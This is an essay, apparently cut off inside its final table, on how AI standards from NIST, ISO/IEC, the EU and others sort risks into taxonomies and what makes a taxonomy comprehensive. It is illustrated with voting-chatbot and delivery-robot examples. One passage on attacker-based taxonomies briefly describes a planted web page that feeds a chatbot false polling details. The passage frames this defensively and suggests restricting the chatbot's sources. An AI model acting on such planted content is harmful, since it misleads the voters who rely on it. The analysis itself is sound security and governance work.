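# Designing risk taxonomies for AI standards: comprehensiveness, guiding principles and arbitrary selection

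## What a risk taxonomy does in an AI standard

A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for risks, with a rule for sorting risks into them. Standards for artificial intelligence usually contain one. A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out how organisations should do something, such as manage the risks of an AI system. Lawyers would distinguish standards from frameworks and codes of practice, but companies use all three in much the same way, so "standard" covers all three here. Readers learn from the taxonomy which risks to look for. If it has a heading for security but none for the effect of a product on its users' mental health, a company that works down the list will probably spend its time on security.

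Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that ranks incoming patients by urgency. The developer trained it on records that include few people over eighty, and it puts an old woman with an unusual heart attack near the bottom of the queue. She dies waiting. Her death is the harm, meaning damage to people, groups, property, rights, society or the environment. The gap in the training data is the risk source, meaning something that can give rise to harm. Before the harm occurred, the hospital had only a risk, which is a possible harm considered with its likelihood and severity. The hospital would use a taxonomy to classify that risk, perhaps under "bias", "reliability" or "harm to health".

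A glossary can look similar to a risk taxonomy, but it defines terms and doesn't list risks. For example, the risk management glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives readers no risks to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) includes both a taxonomy and a glossary in a November 2026 draft on attacks against machine-learning systems. The draft groups attacks by criteria such as the stage of the system's life and the attacker's goals, and defines security terms separately.

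A risk register is one organisation's record of the risks it has found in its own systems. A hospital's register might have an entry for "triage model, patients over eighty". The standard provides the same headings for every hospital, and each hospital writes its own entries under them.

A severity ranking sorts AI systems by how strictly to treat them. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has such a ranking. *Risk levels*, a guide to the Act by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts email spam filters and computer games that use AI in the same group, which has few or no rules. Spam filters and games can go wrong in mostly different ways, and the ranking doesn't help identify them.

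### Two definitions of risk

Standards use two definitions of risk, the one given above and one from general management. ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk. Under a note to the definition, an effect is any deviation from what people expected, so effects can be positive as well as negative.

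Product safety law defines risk in terms of harm to people. In the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, risk combines the probability that a hazard causes harm with the severity of that harm (EUR-Lex, 2026). The AI Act's definition is almost the same. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Neither definition includes an organisation's objectives.

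The choice of definition matters because a risk that does not meet it is left off the list. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris's post for the Alan Turing Institute, mentions an AI system that works well and makes money but harms some users psychologically, for instance by addicting them. If the system is a companion chatbot and the company's objective is revenue, addiction helps meet that objective because addicted users pay. Under ISO 31000, which defines risk by its effect on objectives, the addiction is then listed only if somebody foresees a lawsuit or bad press, and probably under "legal" or "reputational" costs. The company could also make its users' wellbeing an objective, since ISO 31000 leaves the choice of objectives open. The product-safety definition includes the psychological harm regardless of who profits. However, the possibility that the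 chatbot flops and the company loses its investment without anyone being hurt is a risk under ISO 31000 but not under the product-safety definition.

The risks covered by the product-safety definition depend on what counts as harm. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises writers of safety standards, limits harm to people's health, property and the environment, according to the definition quoted in IADC's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon. Leone de Castris describes the Guide's notion of harm as including interference with fundamental rights, but the Guide's definition does not mention rights. The AI Act's list of definitions has no entry for "harm", but it mentions fundamental rights under "serious incident" and "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most advanced general-purpose models. If the chatbot leaked what users told it in confidence to advertisers, a standard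 writer could leave the leak out by following Guide 51 to the letter, but would have a hard time doing so when working from the AI Act.

NIST borrowed from both traditions. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad, as in ISO 31000. But the harm can fall on "individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment, and the planet". Leone de Castris counts this as an organisational definition, which seems too simple. The definition doesn't mention the organisation's objectives, and a reader who applied it to the chatbot would list the addiction straight away. Objectives come in at a later step, when the framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it is ready to bear to achieve them.

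### Who writes the documents

NIST wrote its framework because Congress required it to in a 2020 law. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comment on a concept paper and then on two drafts. The work took 18 months, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page reports more than 240 contributing organisations. With the first draft, NIST (2022) asked readers whether the text "appropriately covers and addresses AI risks", with answers due by 29 April 2022. Anyone could comment, but commenters had no vote, and NIST decided what to include. Use of the framework is voluntary.

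The agency in turn answers to the government of the day. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST is now revising the framework. Since an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies have used "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so both names cover the same systems.

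ISO is a federation of national standards bodies. It works closely with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which is why many AI standards carry both names. A technical committee drafts the text, and any national body with an interest in the subject has the right to a seat on it. The draft then goes to all the national bodies for a vote. Under the rules printed in the 2009 edition of ISO 31000, at least 75% of those that vote must approve the draft before it can be published. They vote on the whole draft, so if it leaves out a category that a national body wants, that body has to decide whether the omission justifies rejecting everything else. ISO standards are also voluntary, unless a law or a contract makes them binding.

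European standards can carry more legal weight. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn the general requirements of an EU law into working rules. Industry experts do most of this work, alongside a smaller proportion of people from civil society and trade unions, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. If the Commission accepts the result, it becomes a "harmonised standard", and the authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that decline must show in some other way that they comply, which is usually more work.

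These standards are late for the AI Act. CSIS reported in late 2024 that CEN and CENELEC were aiming for April 2025, but the Commission did not announce until 19 October 2026 that the EU's Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes it as the first harmonised standard for quality management of high-risk AI systems. After amendments in 2026, the Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards are developed, and the European Ombudsman has asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

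The EU had a code of practice written for the most advanced general-purpose models because their obligations took effect within a year of the Act's entry into force, too soon for this procedure.

 

The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who drafted the code with four working groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on finding, reducing and governing systemic risk. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary in September 2024. According to CSIS, more than two thirds were individual experts and academics, and 4% were developers of the models. The developers also had a separate workshop with the AI Office, and CSIS suspected early in the process that the important discussions would happen there. The first draft opened with a taxonomy of systemic risk. Developers may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the law.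 CSIS expected that following the code would have an effect close to a presumption of conformity, a term the law reserves for harmonised standards.

### From the standard into practice

Suppose the standard that the companion chatbot's maker follows has no category for emotional dependence. Somebody at the company, or a consultant, first turns the standard into a checklist. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, is an example of this step. It takes a measure in the EU code that names four responsibilities for managing risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), interprets the wording as a lawyer would, and produces a detailed checklist. The report also draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, so a checklist can be more detailed than its source, but its outline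 still comes from the text. The report's checklist covers responsibilities rather than risks, but a checklist of risks made in the same way from the chatbot maker's standard would have no line for emotional dependence.

A taxonomy also affects what gets tested. The first draft of the EU code tied technical safeguards to indicators for each systemic risk, and a risk without a category has no indicator. NIST warns that a risk that cannot be measured is not necessarily low. Readers can easily forget this when a results page shows twenty passes and omits the risks nobody tested.

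Auditors and inspectors also work from lists. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, has issued a framework for examiners who inspect banks' use of AI (OCC, 2026). It has chapters on testing, internal audit and reporting, and a summary table that pairs each part of the framework with an "illustrative SI-specific risk". Because these risks are illustrative, examiners can ask about others, but they have limited time at each bank and will presumably start with the table.

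Finally, a taxonomy affects which incidents are reported. The AI Act recognises four kinds of serious incident: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A malfunction that leads to none of these does not count, so a chatbot user who gives up friends and work for a year, without serious damage to health, may never appear in the figures. A list organised differently would capture other cases. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that starts from causes and covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

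The gap can then persist when the standard is revised. NIST says it will add risks to later versions of its guide to the risks of generative AI, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, as "empirical evidence indicates additional risks". If that evidence came mainly from incident reports, and the reports followed the old categories, a missing risk would be hard to add. Journalists, courts and researchers also supply evidence, so a missing risk could still be added. The whole chain is an inference, because each of these documents shows one link and none of them follows a single missing category from start to finish.

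However, users may add risks of their own. ISO 31000 lets any organisation adapt its guidelines. NIST encourages organisations to identify and track risks as they emerge, and recommends in the core of its framework that they use diverse teams, possibly with people from outside, because such teams can spot what others have missed. Leone de Castris calls the taxonomy in the Turing Institute post "not exhaustive" and hopes only that a shared list will help companies find at least some of their risks.

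How well this permission makes up for an omission depends on who uses the standard. The chatbot company has to think of emotional dependence to add it to its list, then pay to test for it, while a competitor can follow the same standard and do neither. A large developer with its own risk staff might manage that, but a small firm seems more likely to use the list unchanged. NIST partly acknowledges this, saying that organisations need the right incentives and culture to manage risk well and that using the framework will not by itself provide them.

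## How a taxonomy sorts risks

A risk taxonomy can sort risks by what causes them, who suffers from them, who is responsible for them or how an organisation can measure them. The property it sorts by is its basis of division. The choice of property determines much of what the taxonomy can include, because a risk without that property fits no category. A taxonomy that sorts by the attacker's goal, for example, has no category for accidents, because they have no attacker.

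Suppose a woman asks a chatbot on election day where she can vote and until when. It gives her the address of a school and a closing time of eight o'clock, but last year the city moved the polling station to a library, which closes at seven. She reaches the library too late to vote. Nobody knows yet why the chatbot got it wrong. It may have learned an old address, somebody may have planted a false web page, or a political campaign may have built the chatbot to keep people in her part of town from voting. Which category of a taxonomy this case belongs in, and whether it fits any, depends on the taxonomy's basis of division.

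### NIST's three classes

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk*, a draft dated 15 October 2021, sorts a dozen sources of risk into three classes. NIST published it while preparing its AI Risk Management Framework. Earlier that year, the agency had proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI and asked the public about them. In the draft, NIST considered the replies along with three policy documents: the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and a US executive order on federal agencies' use of AI.

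The technical attributes are those that designers and developers control directly and can measure with standard tests, or may one day measure automatically. NIST listed four:

- accuracy, or whether the model correctly captures a relationship in its training data
- reliability, or whether the output stays nearly the same when the input changes a little
- robustness, or whether the model works in settings outside its training
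- resilience or security, or whether the model withstands attacks and unexpected changes

Socio-technical attributes require a person to make or interpret the judgment. Explainability concerns whether users understand how the model works, and interpretability concerns whether they can make sense of its output for the purpose at hand. The others are privacy, safety and managing bias. NIST's guiding principles are fairness, accountability and transparency, which are broad social values that "cannot be measured consistently across domains" because they depend on context.

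The taxonomy classifies each entry by how someone would assess a system against it. For accuracy, an engineer runs a test; for interpretability, a researcher questions users; and for fairness, a society has to work out what it wants. NIST expected designers to write the technical attributes into requirements documents as measures of performance and to manage them much as engineers manage other risks. For the principles, experts first have to turn a value into technical requirements. A project manager can therefore tell from the list roughly what kind of work each entry will take.

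In the voter's case, the developer would probably begin with accuracy, asking the chatbot a thousand questions about polling stations and comparing its answers with the city's list. But NIST defined accuracy in terms of the training data. If that data contained the old address, the chatbot captured it correctly, and the mistake belongs under robustness because the address has changed since the data was collected. The developer might also check whether users mistake a fluent answer for an official one, which falls under interpretability, and whether wrong answers are more common in some districts, which falls under fairness.

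These questions are all about properties of the chatbot, so there is no entry for the lost vote or for the campaign that might have built the chatbot to mislead people. NIST's 2023 framework did include harm to democratic participation among its examples of harm, but in a separate chapter, so a company that works down the characteristics won't come across it.

NIST also had trouble following its own rule. It gave privacy as an example of a social value when introducing the guiding principles, but then listed it as a socio-technical attribute. It introduced transparency as part of how people perceive AI systems, which should make it a socio-technical attribute, but then listed it as a guiding principle. In the entry on transparency, it called users' perceptions "crucial".

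Those could be slips in an early draft, but other entries are hard to place too. The draft classes fairness as a guiding principle and safety as a socio-technical attribute, yet NIST wrote that culture determines the standards for both. NIST also thought psychometric tests could readily measure how people's interpretations differ, which is odd for something in the class that depends on human judgment. Researchers were still developing specific measures for security, even though it is supposedly one of the measurable attributes.

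Most of these properties seem to fall partly into every class. An engineer can test how often the voting chatbot reveals one user's home address to another. How much the leak matters is a judgment, and NIST acknowledged that it varies between cultures and individuals. Privacy is also a value that a society may or may not rank above convenience. The classes describe three kinds of work on the same property, so they can't reliably sort the properties.

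The rule also split categories that other bodies had established. The EU guidelines have a single principle of "technical robustness and safety". In the table that matches its taxonomy to the policy documents, NIST had to put technical robustness with the technical attributes and safety with the socio-technical ones. It also separated non-discrimination from diversity and fairness, though the EU had kept all three together.

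### Criticism of the first full draft

NIST kept the three classes and their twelve entries in the first full draft of the framework in March 2022. It wrote that socio-technical characteristics "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". The word "yet" means that an entry's class can change over time. Once somebody automates a good test for bias, bias ought to become a technical characteristic. NIST no longer gave privacy as an example of a guiding principle, but it still described transparency as socio-technical and listed it as a principle. It also moved some content between entries, so a test with small changes to the input would have measured reliability in October 2021 but robustness in March 2022.

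One commenter on the March draft pointed out that researchers were already developing and automating metrics for some socio-technical characteristics, so the line between these and the technical ones was less clear than NIST had made it. The commenter also questioned whether the guiding principles belonged in the taxonomy, since a model has a certain accuracy, with associated risks, but it is less clear that it has an accountability in the same sense. The commenter suggested that NIST instead show how reducing the risk attached to each characteristic affects the principles. In the voter's case, an entry for accuracy could then record that wrong addresses also make the chatbot unfair if they are concentrated in some districts.

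In notes that the consultancy Avanade sent to NIST, Chris McClean objected to some of the entries themselves. McClean argued that privacy is an outcome, not a characteristic, because people expect a system to respect their privacy but don't expect the system to be private. By the same reasoning, mitigating bias is something an organisation does, and the characteristic would be fairness.

### Seven characteristics

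The second draft, of 18 August 2022, had no classes. NIST instead listed seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, called this one of the most significant changes and noted that none of the seven ranked above the others. All twelve entries of 2021 found a place among them:

| Entries in 2021 | Class in 2021 | Characteristic from August 2022 |
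|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability, robustness | Technical | Valid and reliable |
| Resilience or security | Technical | Secure and resilient |
| Explainability, interpretability | Socio-technical | Explainable and interpretable |
| Privacy | Socio-technical | Privacy-enhanced |
| Safety | Socio-technical | Safe |
| Managing bias | Socio-technical | Fair, with bias managed |
| Fairness | Guiding principle | Fair, with bias managed |
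| Accountability, transparency | Guiding principle | Transparent and accountable |

NIST gave no specific reason for the change, saying in its note to reviewers only that the draft incorporated "constructive feedback". The wording of successive drafts suggests a reason. In October 2021 and again in March 2022, NIST wrote that people must use their judgment to choose metrics and thresholds, and it treated this as a feature of the socio-technical class. In August 2022 it wrote nearly the same sentence about all the characteristics. If accuracy needs human judgment as safety does, there is little basis for putting them in different classes. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of the final framework of January 2023, NIST wrote that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes".

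The change was smaller than it looks. Of the seven characteristics, only fairness with bias managed combines entries from different classes, and validity is the only property in the headings that was not an entry in 2021. NIST regrouped the entries but still listed good properties of AI systems, so the lost vote has no heading in either the 2021 or the 2023 version.

A new definition of accuracy affected the voter's case more than the new grouping did. In the second draft, NIST adopted an ISO/IEC definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". An outdated address is inaccurate under this definition even if the chatbot reproduced its training data perfectly.

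NIST also gave up the distinction between characteristics a machine can test and those that need people, so a project manager can't tell from the list of seven which are which. The final version restored some structure. NIST made "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for the other characteristics, and drew "accountable and transparent" as a box that relates to all of them. Putting validity first suits the voting chatbot, because a voter who gets the wrong address isn't helped much by an explanation of how the chatbot arrived at it.

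McClean still objected to the second draft. In Avanade's notes to NIST, McClean wrote that if the characteristics were supposed to be categories of risk, it would be easier to think of each as a "risk to X", where X might be human safety or personal privacy. Transparency, security and resilience would then be controls that reduce those risks. This scheme sorts risks by type of harm, so it would finally have an entry for the harm to the voter, perhaps "risk to the right to vote". But that one entry would cover the old address, the planted web page and the dishonest campaign, which each need a different remedy.

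### Sorting by cause

ISO and the IEC provide two kinds of list, one of objectives and one of risk sources. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023), their guidance on managing AI risk, puts them in separate annexes. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), their standard for AI management systems, has much the same lists in a single annex. The pairing follows from ISO's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, under which a risk source matters because it threatens an objective.

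Several objectives, such as fairness, privacy, safety, security and robustness, resemble NIST's characteristics. Others, such as environmental impact, maintainability and expertise in AI, have no counterpart among NIST's headings. The risk sources include the complexity of the system's environment, the level of automation, problems with machine learning and its data, hardware faults and problems in the system's life cycle. The annexes are for information, and an organisation can choose other entries.

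The risk sources help catch the voter's problem early. Someone working through them would ask who updates the chatbot when the city moves a polling station, and whether anyone checks its answers before voters read them. These questions are useful months before the election, before the chatbot has given a wrong answer. The voter herself is easier to overlook in the listed objectives. A newspaper that runs the chatbot to attract readers could go through all of them without coming across the right to vote, unless it interpreted "fairness" very broadly.

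The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, sorts risks from general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) defines malicious use as intentionally using AI to cause harm, malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended parameters, and systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread use. The taxonomy therefore separates malicious use from malfunctions by intent and identifies systemic risks by scale.

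If the chatbot had merely learned an old address, its answer was a malfunction. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' summary, *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), uses misleading information as its example of a malfunction. If a campaign built the chatbot to keep people at home, the same answer is malicious use and would go under "influence and manipulation" in that part of the review. The planted web page is hard to classify, because an outsider intends harm and the chatbot also fails. If a third of the city relies on the same chatbot, the mistake is arguably a systemic risk as well.

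These categories require an investigator to ask early on whether anyone caused the incident on purpose, which matters for deciding between a repair and a prosecution. NIST now uses similar terms, such as misuse and malfunction, for AI incidents. However, the investigator can't classify the case until the cause is known, and on the evening of the election the city knows only that a door was locked and a voter is angry. Elections also have no heading of their own in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose two headings under systemic risks are labour markets and human autonomy.

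*Building safe artificial intelligence* (2018), by Ortega, Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind, sorts risks by the kind of engineering work that safety requires. It divides that work into specification (defining what the system should do), robustness (keeping the system within safe limits when circumstances change or somebody interferes) and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system while it runs).

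The voting chatbot could have failed on all three counts. Its specification may have been at fault, with training that rewarded confident answers when the developer wanted correct ones. It wasn't robust to the polling station's move, and for lack of assurance nobody noticed the wrong answers until voters complained. The developer can then see which team should deal with each fault. Now suppose that the campaign built the chatbot to mislead. It does exactly what its makers specified, it copes when the city moves another polling station, and they monitor it closely, so it passes on all three counts. The scheme defines failure from the operator's point of view, which is reasonable for a research team planning its own work but would be a serious weakness in a standard that had no other list.

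### Sorting by what others have already named

A taxonomy can also start from existing rules. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) bases its taxonomy on eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine developers of AI models. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions went through the documents line by line, extracted the risks each one explicitly mentions, gave each risk one name across all documents, and grouped the results from the bottom up. The taxonomy has 314 specific categories in 45 groups, which form 16 larger groups and then four top-level ones: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

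A risk gets onto this list when a government or company has named it. This works surprisingly well for the voter. One of the 45 groups is "Deterring Democratic Participation", whose categories include discouraging people from voting and misrepresenting voting qualifications. NIST's characteristics and the ISO/IEC annexes have nothing that fits the voter's case as closely. However, OpenAI was the only developer whose policies covered the group.

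The group fits the dishonest campaign much better than the honest mistake. The company policies are mostly acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, and a chatbot that gets an address wrong on its own doesn't violate them. The researchers also left out documents that cover only general problems of AI models, such as trustworthiness or hallucination (when a model makes things up), without specifying risks in later use. The honest mistake is therefore the hardest explanation to place, even though it is the likeliest one for what happened to the voter. One of Google's policies did lead to a category for government services, which could arguably include polling hours.

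For a similar reason, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* excludes the policies under which some developers test models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. It focuses mainly on risks that companies take steps to prohibit legally, because these can be compared most directly with binding government rules. This is a sensible way to study the rules, but a risk can be missing from the taxonomy because companies manage it by some means other than a prohibition.

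A taxonomy compiled from policies and regulations reflects the aims of the people who wrote them. "Subverting state authority" is on the list because Chinese policies mention it, although the researchers say that making companies avoid some such risks amounts to censorship. Disempowering workers is included because of a 2023 US executive order, and no company policy or other regulation in the study covered it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a new edition compiled the same way could omit the category even if nothing had changed for workers.

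The figure of 314 also needs care, because more than two fifths of the categories are combinations. The researchers produced 72 by combining ways of violating privacy with types of sensitive data, and another 60 by combining discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age. NIST has only one heading for privacy and one for fairness, but it doesn't necessarily cover far less ground.

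### Sorting by attacker

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a NIST draft taxonomy and glossary published in November by Hamin and colleagues, classifies attacks in a hierarchy based on the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the type of machine learning, and the stage of the system's life at which the attack takes place. An earlier edition, NIST (2025), had the same arrangement. The new draft shifts the focus to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and NIST has added a separate index of attacks on them.

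A security team can use these properties to describe the planted web page quite precisely. The attack takes place after the chatbot's release. The attacker wants the chatbot to give false answers, has to control a page that it reads, and needs to know very little about the model. The team can then work out a defence, such as letting the chatbot take polling information only from the city's own website. If there was no attacker, the taxonomy would not cover the case, no matter how many votes were lost because of the old address. This limit is reasonable in a document about security, and NIST intends the draft to inform other standards and guides on the security of AI systems. A standard for AI risk in general would also need a list of risks that don't involve an attacker.

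Writers of standards can also combine bases. A taxonomy that crossed types of harm with causes would have a row for lost votes and columns for mistakes, attacks and deliberate misuse, so the voter's case would fit whichever explanation turned out to be true. But the list grows quickly. Ten harms and six causes make sixty combinations, and somebody has to go through them all. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* concedes that companies don't usually try to mitigate each of its 72 privacy risks, but says that going through the types of data could still help them think harder about privacy.

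## What it means for a taxonomy to be comprehensive

A table that crosses ten types of harm with six causes has no place for an eleventh type of harm, however comprehensive it looks. "Comprehensive" can mean that every risk has a place in the taxonomy, that no risk has two places, that the taxonomy names most of the risks on some other list, or that its headings are detailed enough to act on. A taxonomy can have any one of these properties without the others, so readers learn little from the word unless the writer specifies which meaning is intended.

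### Four properties

Suppose a town lets a company run delivery robots on its pavements, and only six things can go wrong. A robot can hit a pedestrian, block a wheelchair user's way, catch fire or film people through their windows. A thief can break it open for the parcel, and a hacker can steer it into traffic. Call the set of these six risks U. A taxonomy has categories C₁ to Cₙ, and each category is the set of risks that the taxonomy's sorting rule puts in it.

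A taxonomy is exhaustive if every risk within scope falls into some category, or C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ = U. The headings "harm to people" and "harm to property" are exhaustive for the robots, but they overlap, since a fire can burn both a bystander and a shopfront. The headings also name none of the six risks, and no single check would reveal both a faulty brake and a camera that points into bedrooms.

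A taxonomy is exclusive if Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ is empty for any two different categories, so no risk falls into more than one. A taxonomy with only one heading, "accidents", is automatically exclusive, but it leaves out the thief and the hacker, and its heading is as vague as the two above.

Coverage is measured against a reference set of risks. If Q is that set and N is the part of Q that the taxonomy names, coverage is |N| / |Q|. Suppose the company's insurer paid out last year for collisions, fires and thefts. A taxonomy with the headings "street incidents (collisions, fires, thefts)" and "crime (thefts)" names all three, so its coverage of the insurer's list is 100%. But thefts appear twice, the hacker is missing, and a company checking for "street incidents" still has to work out several different checks.

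Whether a taxonomy is detailed enough to act on depends on A, the set of checks its users can run. It is detailed enough if, for every category Cᵢ, some check in A would reveal every risk in Cᵢ. The headings "fails to stop for a person" and "fails to stop for a child" meet this condition, since an engineer can roll dummies of two sizes in front of a robot. But they overlap, leave out five of the six risks and cover only one of the insurer's three.

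Outside such an example, nobody has a complete list of U, so writers of a standard can show that a taxonomy is exhaustive only by reasoning about its headings. They can measure coverage by counting how many items in a reference set the taxonomy covers, but the result depends on who compiled the set.

NIST's October 2021 draft conflated some of these properties. It said that the taxonomy "cannot be claimed to be collectively exhaustive", but that the three classes appeared to take account of existing frameworks, which is a claim about coverage. It then predicted that new sources of risk would appear within each class, which assumes that a new risk will fit one of the three. That is close to the exhaustiveness NIST had just disclaimed. The taxonomy's coverage also depends on what counts as naming a risk. In NIST's matching table, all seven principles from the EU's ethics guidelines appear beside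 one of the classes. But none of the twelve entries names human agency and oversight, or environmental and societal well-being, so on a generous count the entries cover five of the seven.

### Risk as a complete list

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, built a list of scenarios into the definition of risk itself. They worked on the safety of nuclear power, where an analyst has to say what could go wrong at a plant, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each line of the answer is a triplet ⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩ of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk R is the whole set:

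R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the town, one triplet might be a collision with a pedestrian, a one-in-fifty chance per year, and a broken leg. Kaplan and Garrick kept probability and damage separate because multiplying them can give a rare disaster the same score as a frequent nuisance.

The first column of this list is in effect a taxonomy. Kaplan and Garrick noted that an entry such as "pipe break" is really a category, since pipes can break in many places and by different amounts, and they asked for categories that don't overlap. They also wanted the table to contain all the scenarios "we can think of", which limits the list to what the analyst knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk, so his list would have seemed complete to him.

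Critics raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government study of nuclear plant accidents. In Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, the critic argues that the real list of scenarios is infinite, so any finite analysis is incomplete. The critic worries only about the scenarios missing from the list, and will never be satisfied, however careful the work.

Kaplan and Garrick accepted that analyses are incomplete but denied that this was a reason not to build reactors, because the alternatives also have risks that nobody has thought of. This is a good answer to someone who wants a guarantee, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks one option has more or worse unforeseen risks than another, as many people feel about new technologies.

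They also made the list logically complete by adding a category, s_{N+1}, for every scenario not included elsewhere. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but argued that it replaces an emotional question about the unknown with an ordinary one about what probability to give the extra category. There is always some evidence about that probability, because an unlisted scenario hasn't happened yet, or somebody would have listed it.

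Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

p(φ | E) = p(φ) · p(E | φ) / p(E)

where φ is how often unlisted scenarios occur and E is the record without any. Suppose the robots have run for a combined 100 years without a surprise, and that surprises would arrive independently at a constant rate. If they came once every ten robot-years on average, the chance of such a quiet record would be e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. If they came once every thousand robot-years, it would be e⁻⁰·¹, or about 90%. The record all but rules out frequent surprises, but it hardly changes the odds of rare ones, so for those the answer depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

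The method also works only if the future resembles past experience. Kaplan and Garrick drew on the records of similar power plants, but a software update can change how every robot in town behaves overnight. They also explained how to estimate the frequency of the extra category but not its damage. A triplet needs both, and damage is hard to estimate when nobody knows what the scenario is. This matters most for catastrophic risks, where the damage is the main reason for concern.

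### Starting from success

A residual category makes a list complete without helping anyone find the risks that belong in it. Scenario structuring, the part of risk analysis that deals with identifying scenarios, offers a more systematic way to find them. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, connected it with Haimes's method for drawing a system as a diagram of many parts. In the 2012 chapter version, the diagram depicts the "success scenario" S₀, in which everything goes as planned. Each box contains actions or results that success requires. The ways these can fail form a set of risk scenarios, and the union of the sets from all the boxes is complete.

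In a successful delivery, S₀, the robot takes the right parcel, leaves the depot, crosses two roads, stops at the right door, hands over the parcel and comes back. The analyst goes through the steps and asks how each could fail. At the crossing, the robot might not see a cyclist, might stop halfway, or might go where a hacker sends it. The analyst doesn't have to think of hackers at the start, because asking how a crossing can fail leads to them fairly naturally. The list is complete in the sense that any unsuccessful delivery must have departed from S₀ somewhere.

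But a robot can complete every step and still film forty bedrooms on the way. The filming is a failure only if the description of success includes respect for people's privacy, so a standard writer who uses this method has to make that description complete instead of the list of failures. ISO 31000 has the same difficulty with a companion chatbot whose makers profit from addiction, because harm to someone whose interests aren't among the objectives doesn't count as a failure. The standard writer should probably ask residents as well as the company what a successful delivery is.

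Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that different methods of structuring can give different sets of scenarios for the same problem. One analyst might divide the robot's failures by stage of the journey and another by component, such as brakes, camera and battery. Their lists may differ even though neither analyst has missed anything. Comparing the lists entry by entry won't show whether they cover the same failures, because a failure "at the crossing" may lie in the brakes, the camera or both.

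### Twenty-seven cells and a decision tree

A taxonomy that only has to be exhaustive is easy to build. For example, a standard writer can sort every risk by whether a human, an AI system or something else causes it, by whether the cause is intentional, unintentional or other, and by whether the risk arises before release, after release or at some other time. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cells. Because "other" covers whatever remains, every risk has exactly one answer to each question, so the cells are both exhaustive and exclusive.

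None of the 27 cells identifies a particular risk. The cell for intentional human acts after release covers the parcel thief, the hacker, a fraudster who clones a voice, and a government that tracks its critics. A company could go through all 27 cells without thinking of any of these examples. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, uses the three questions to describe risks its compilers had already gathered from other documents. This is a sensible use, because the questions aren't needed to identify the risks.

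Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give an even cheaper example. Sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number gives two exhaustive categories that are no help to anyone. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only so far as it reveals new risks or suggests ways of dealing with them. They therefore built an exhaustive taxonomy around accountability, for harms from AI to a whole society. It works like a fault tree, a diagram in which safety engineers start from a failure and branch into its possible causes:

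| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do the creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
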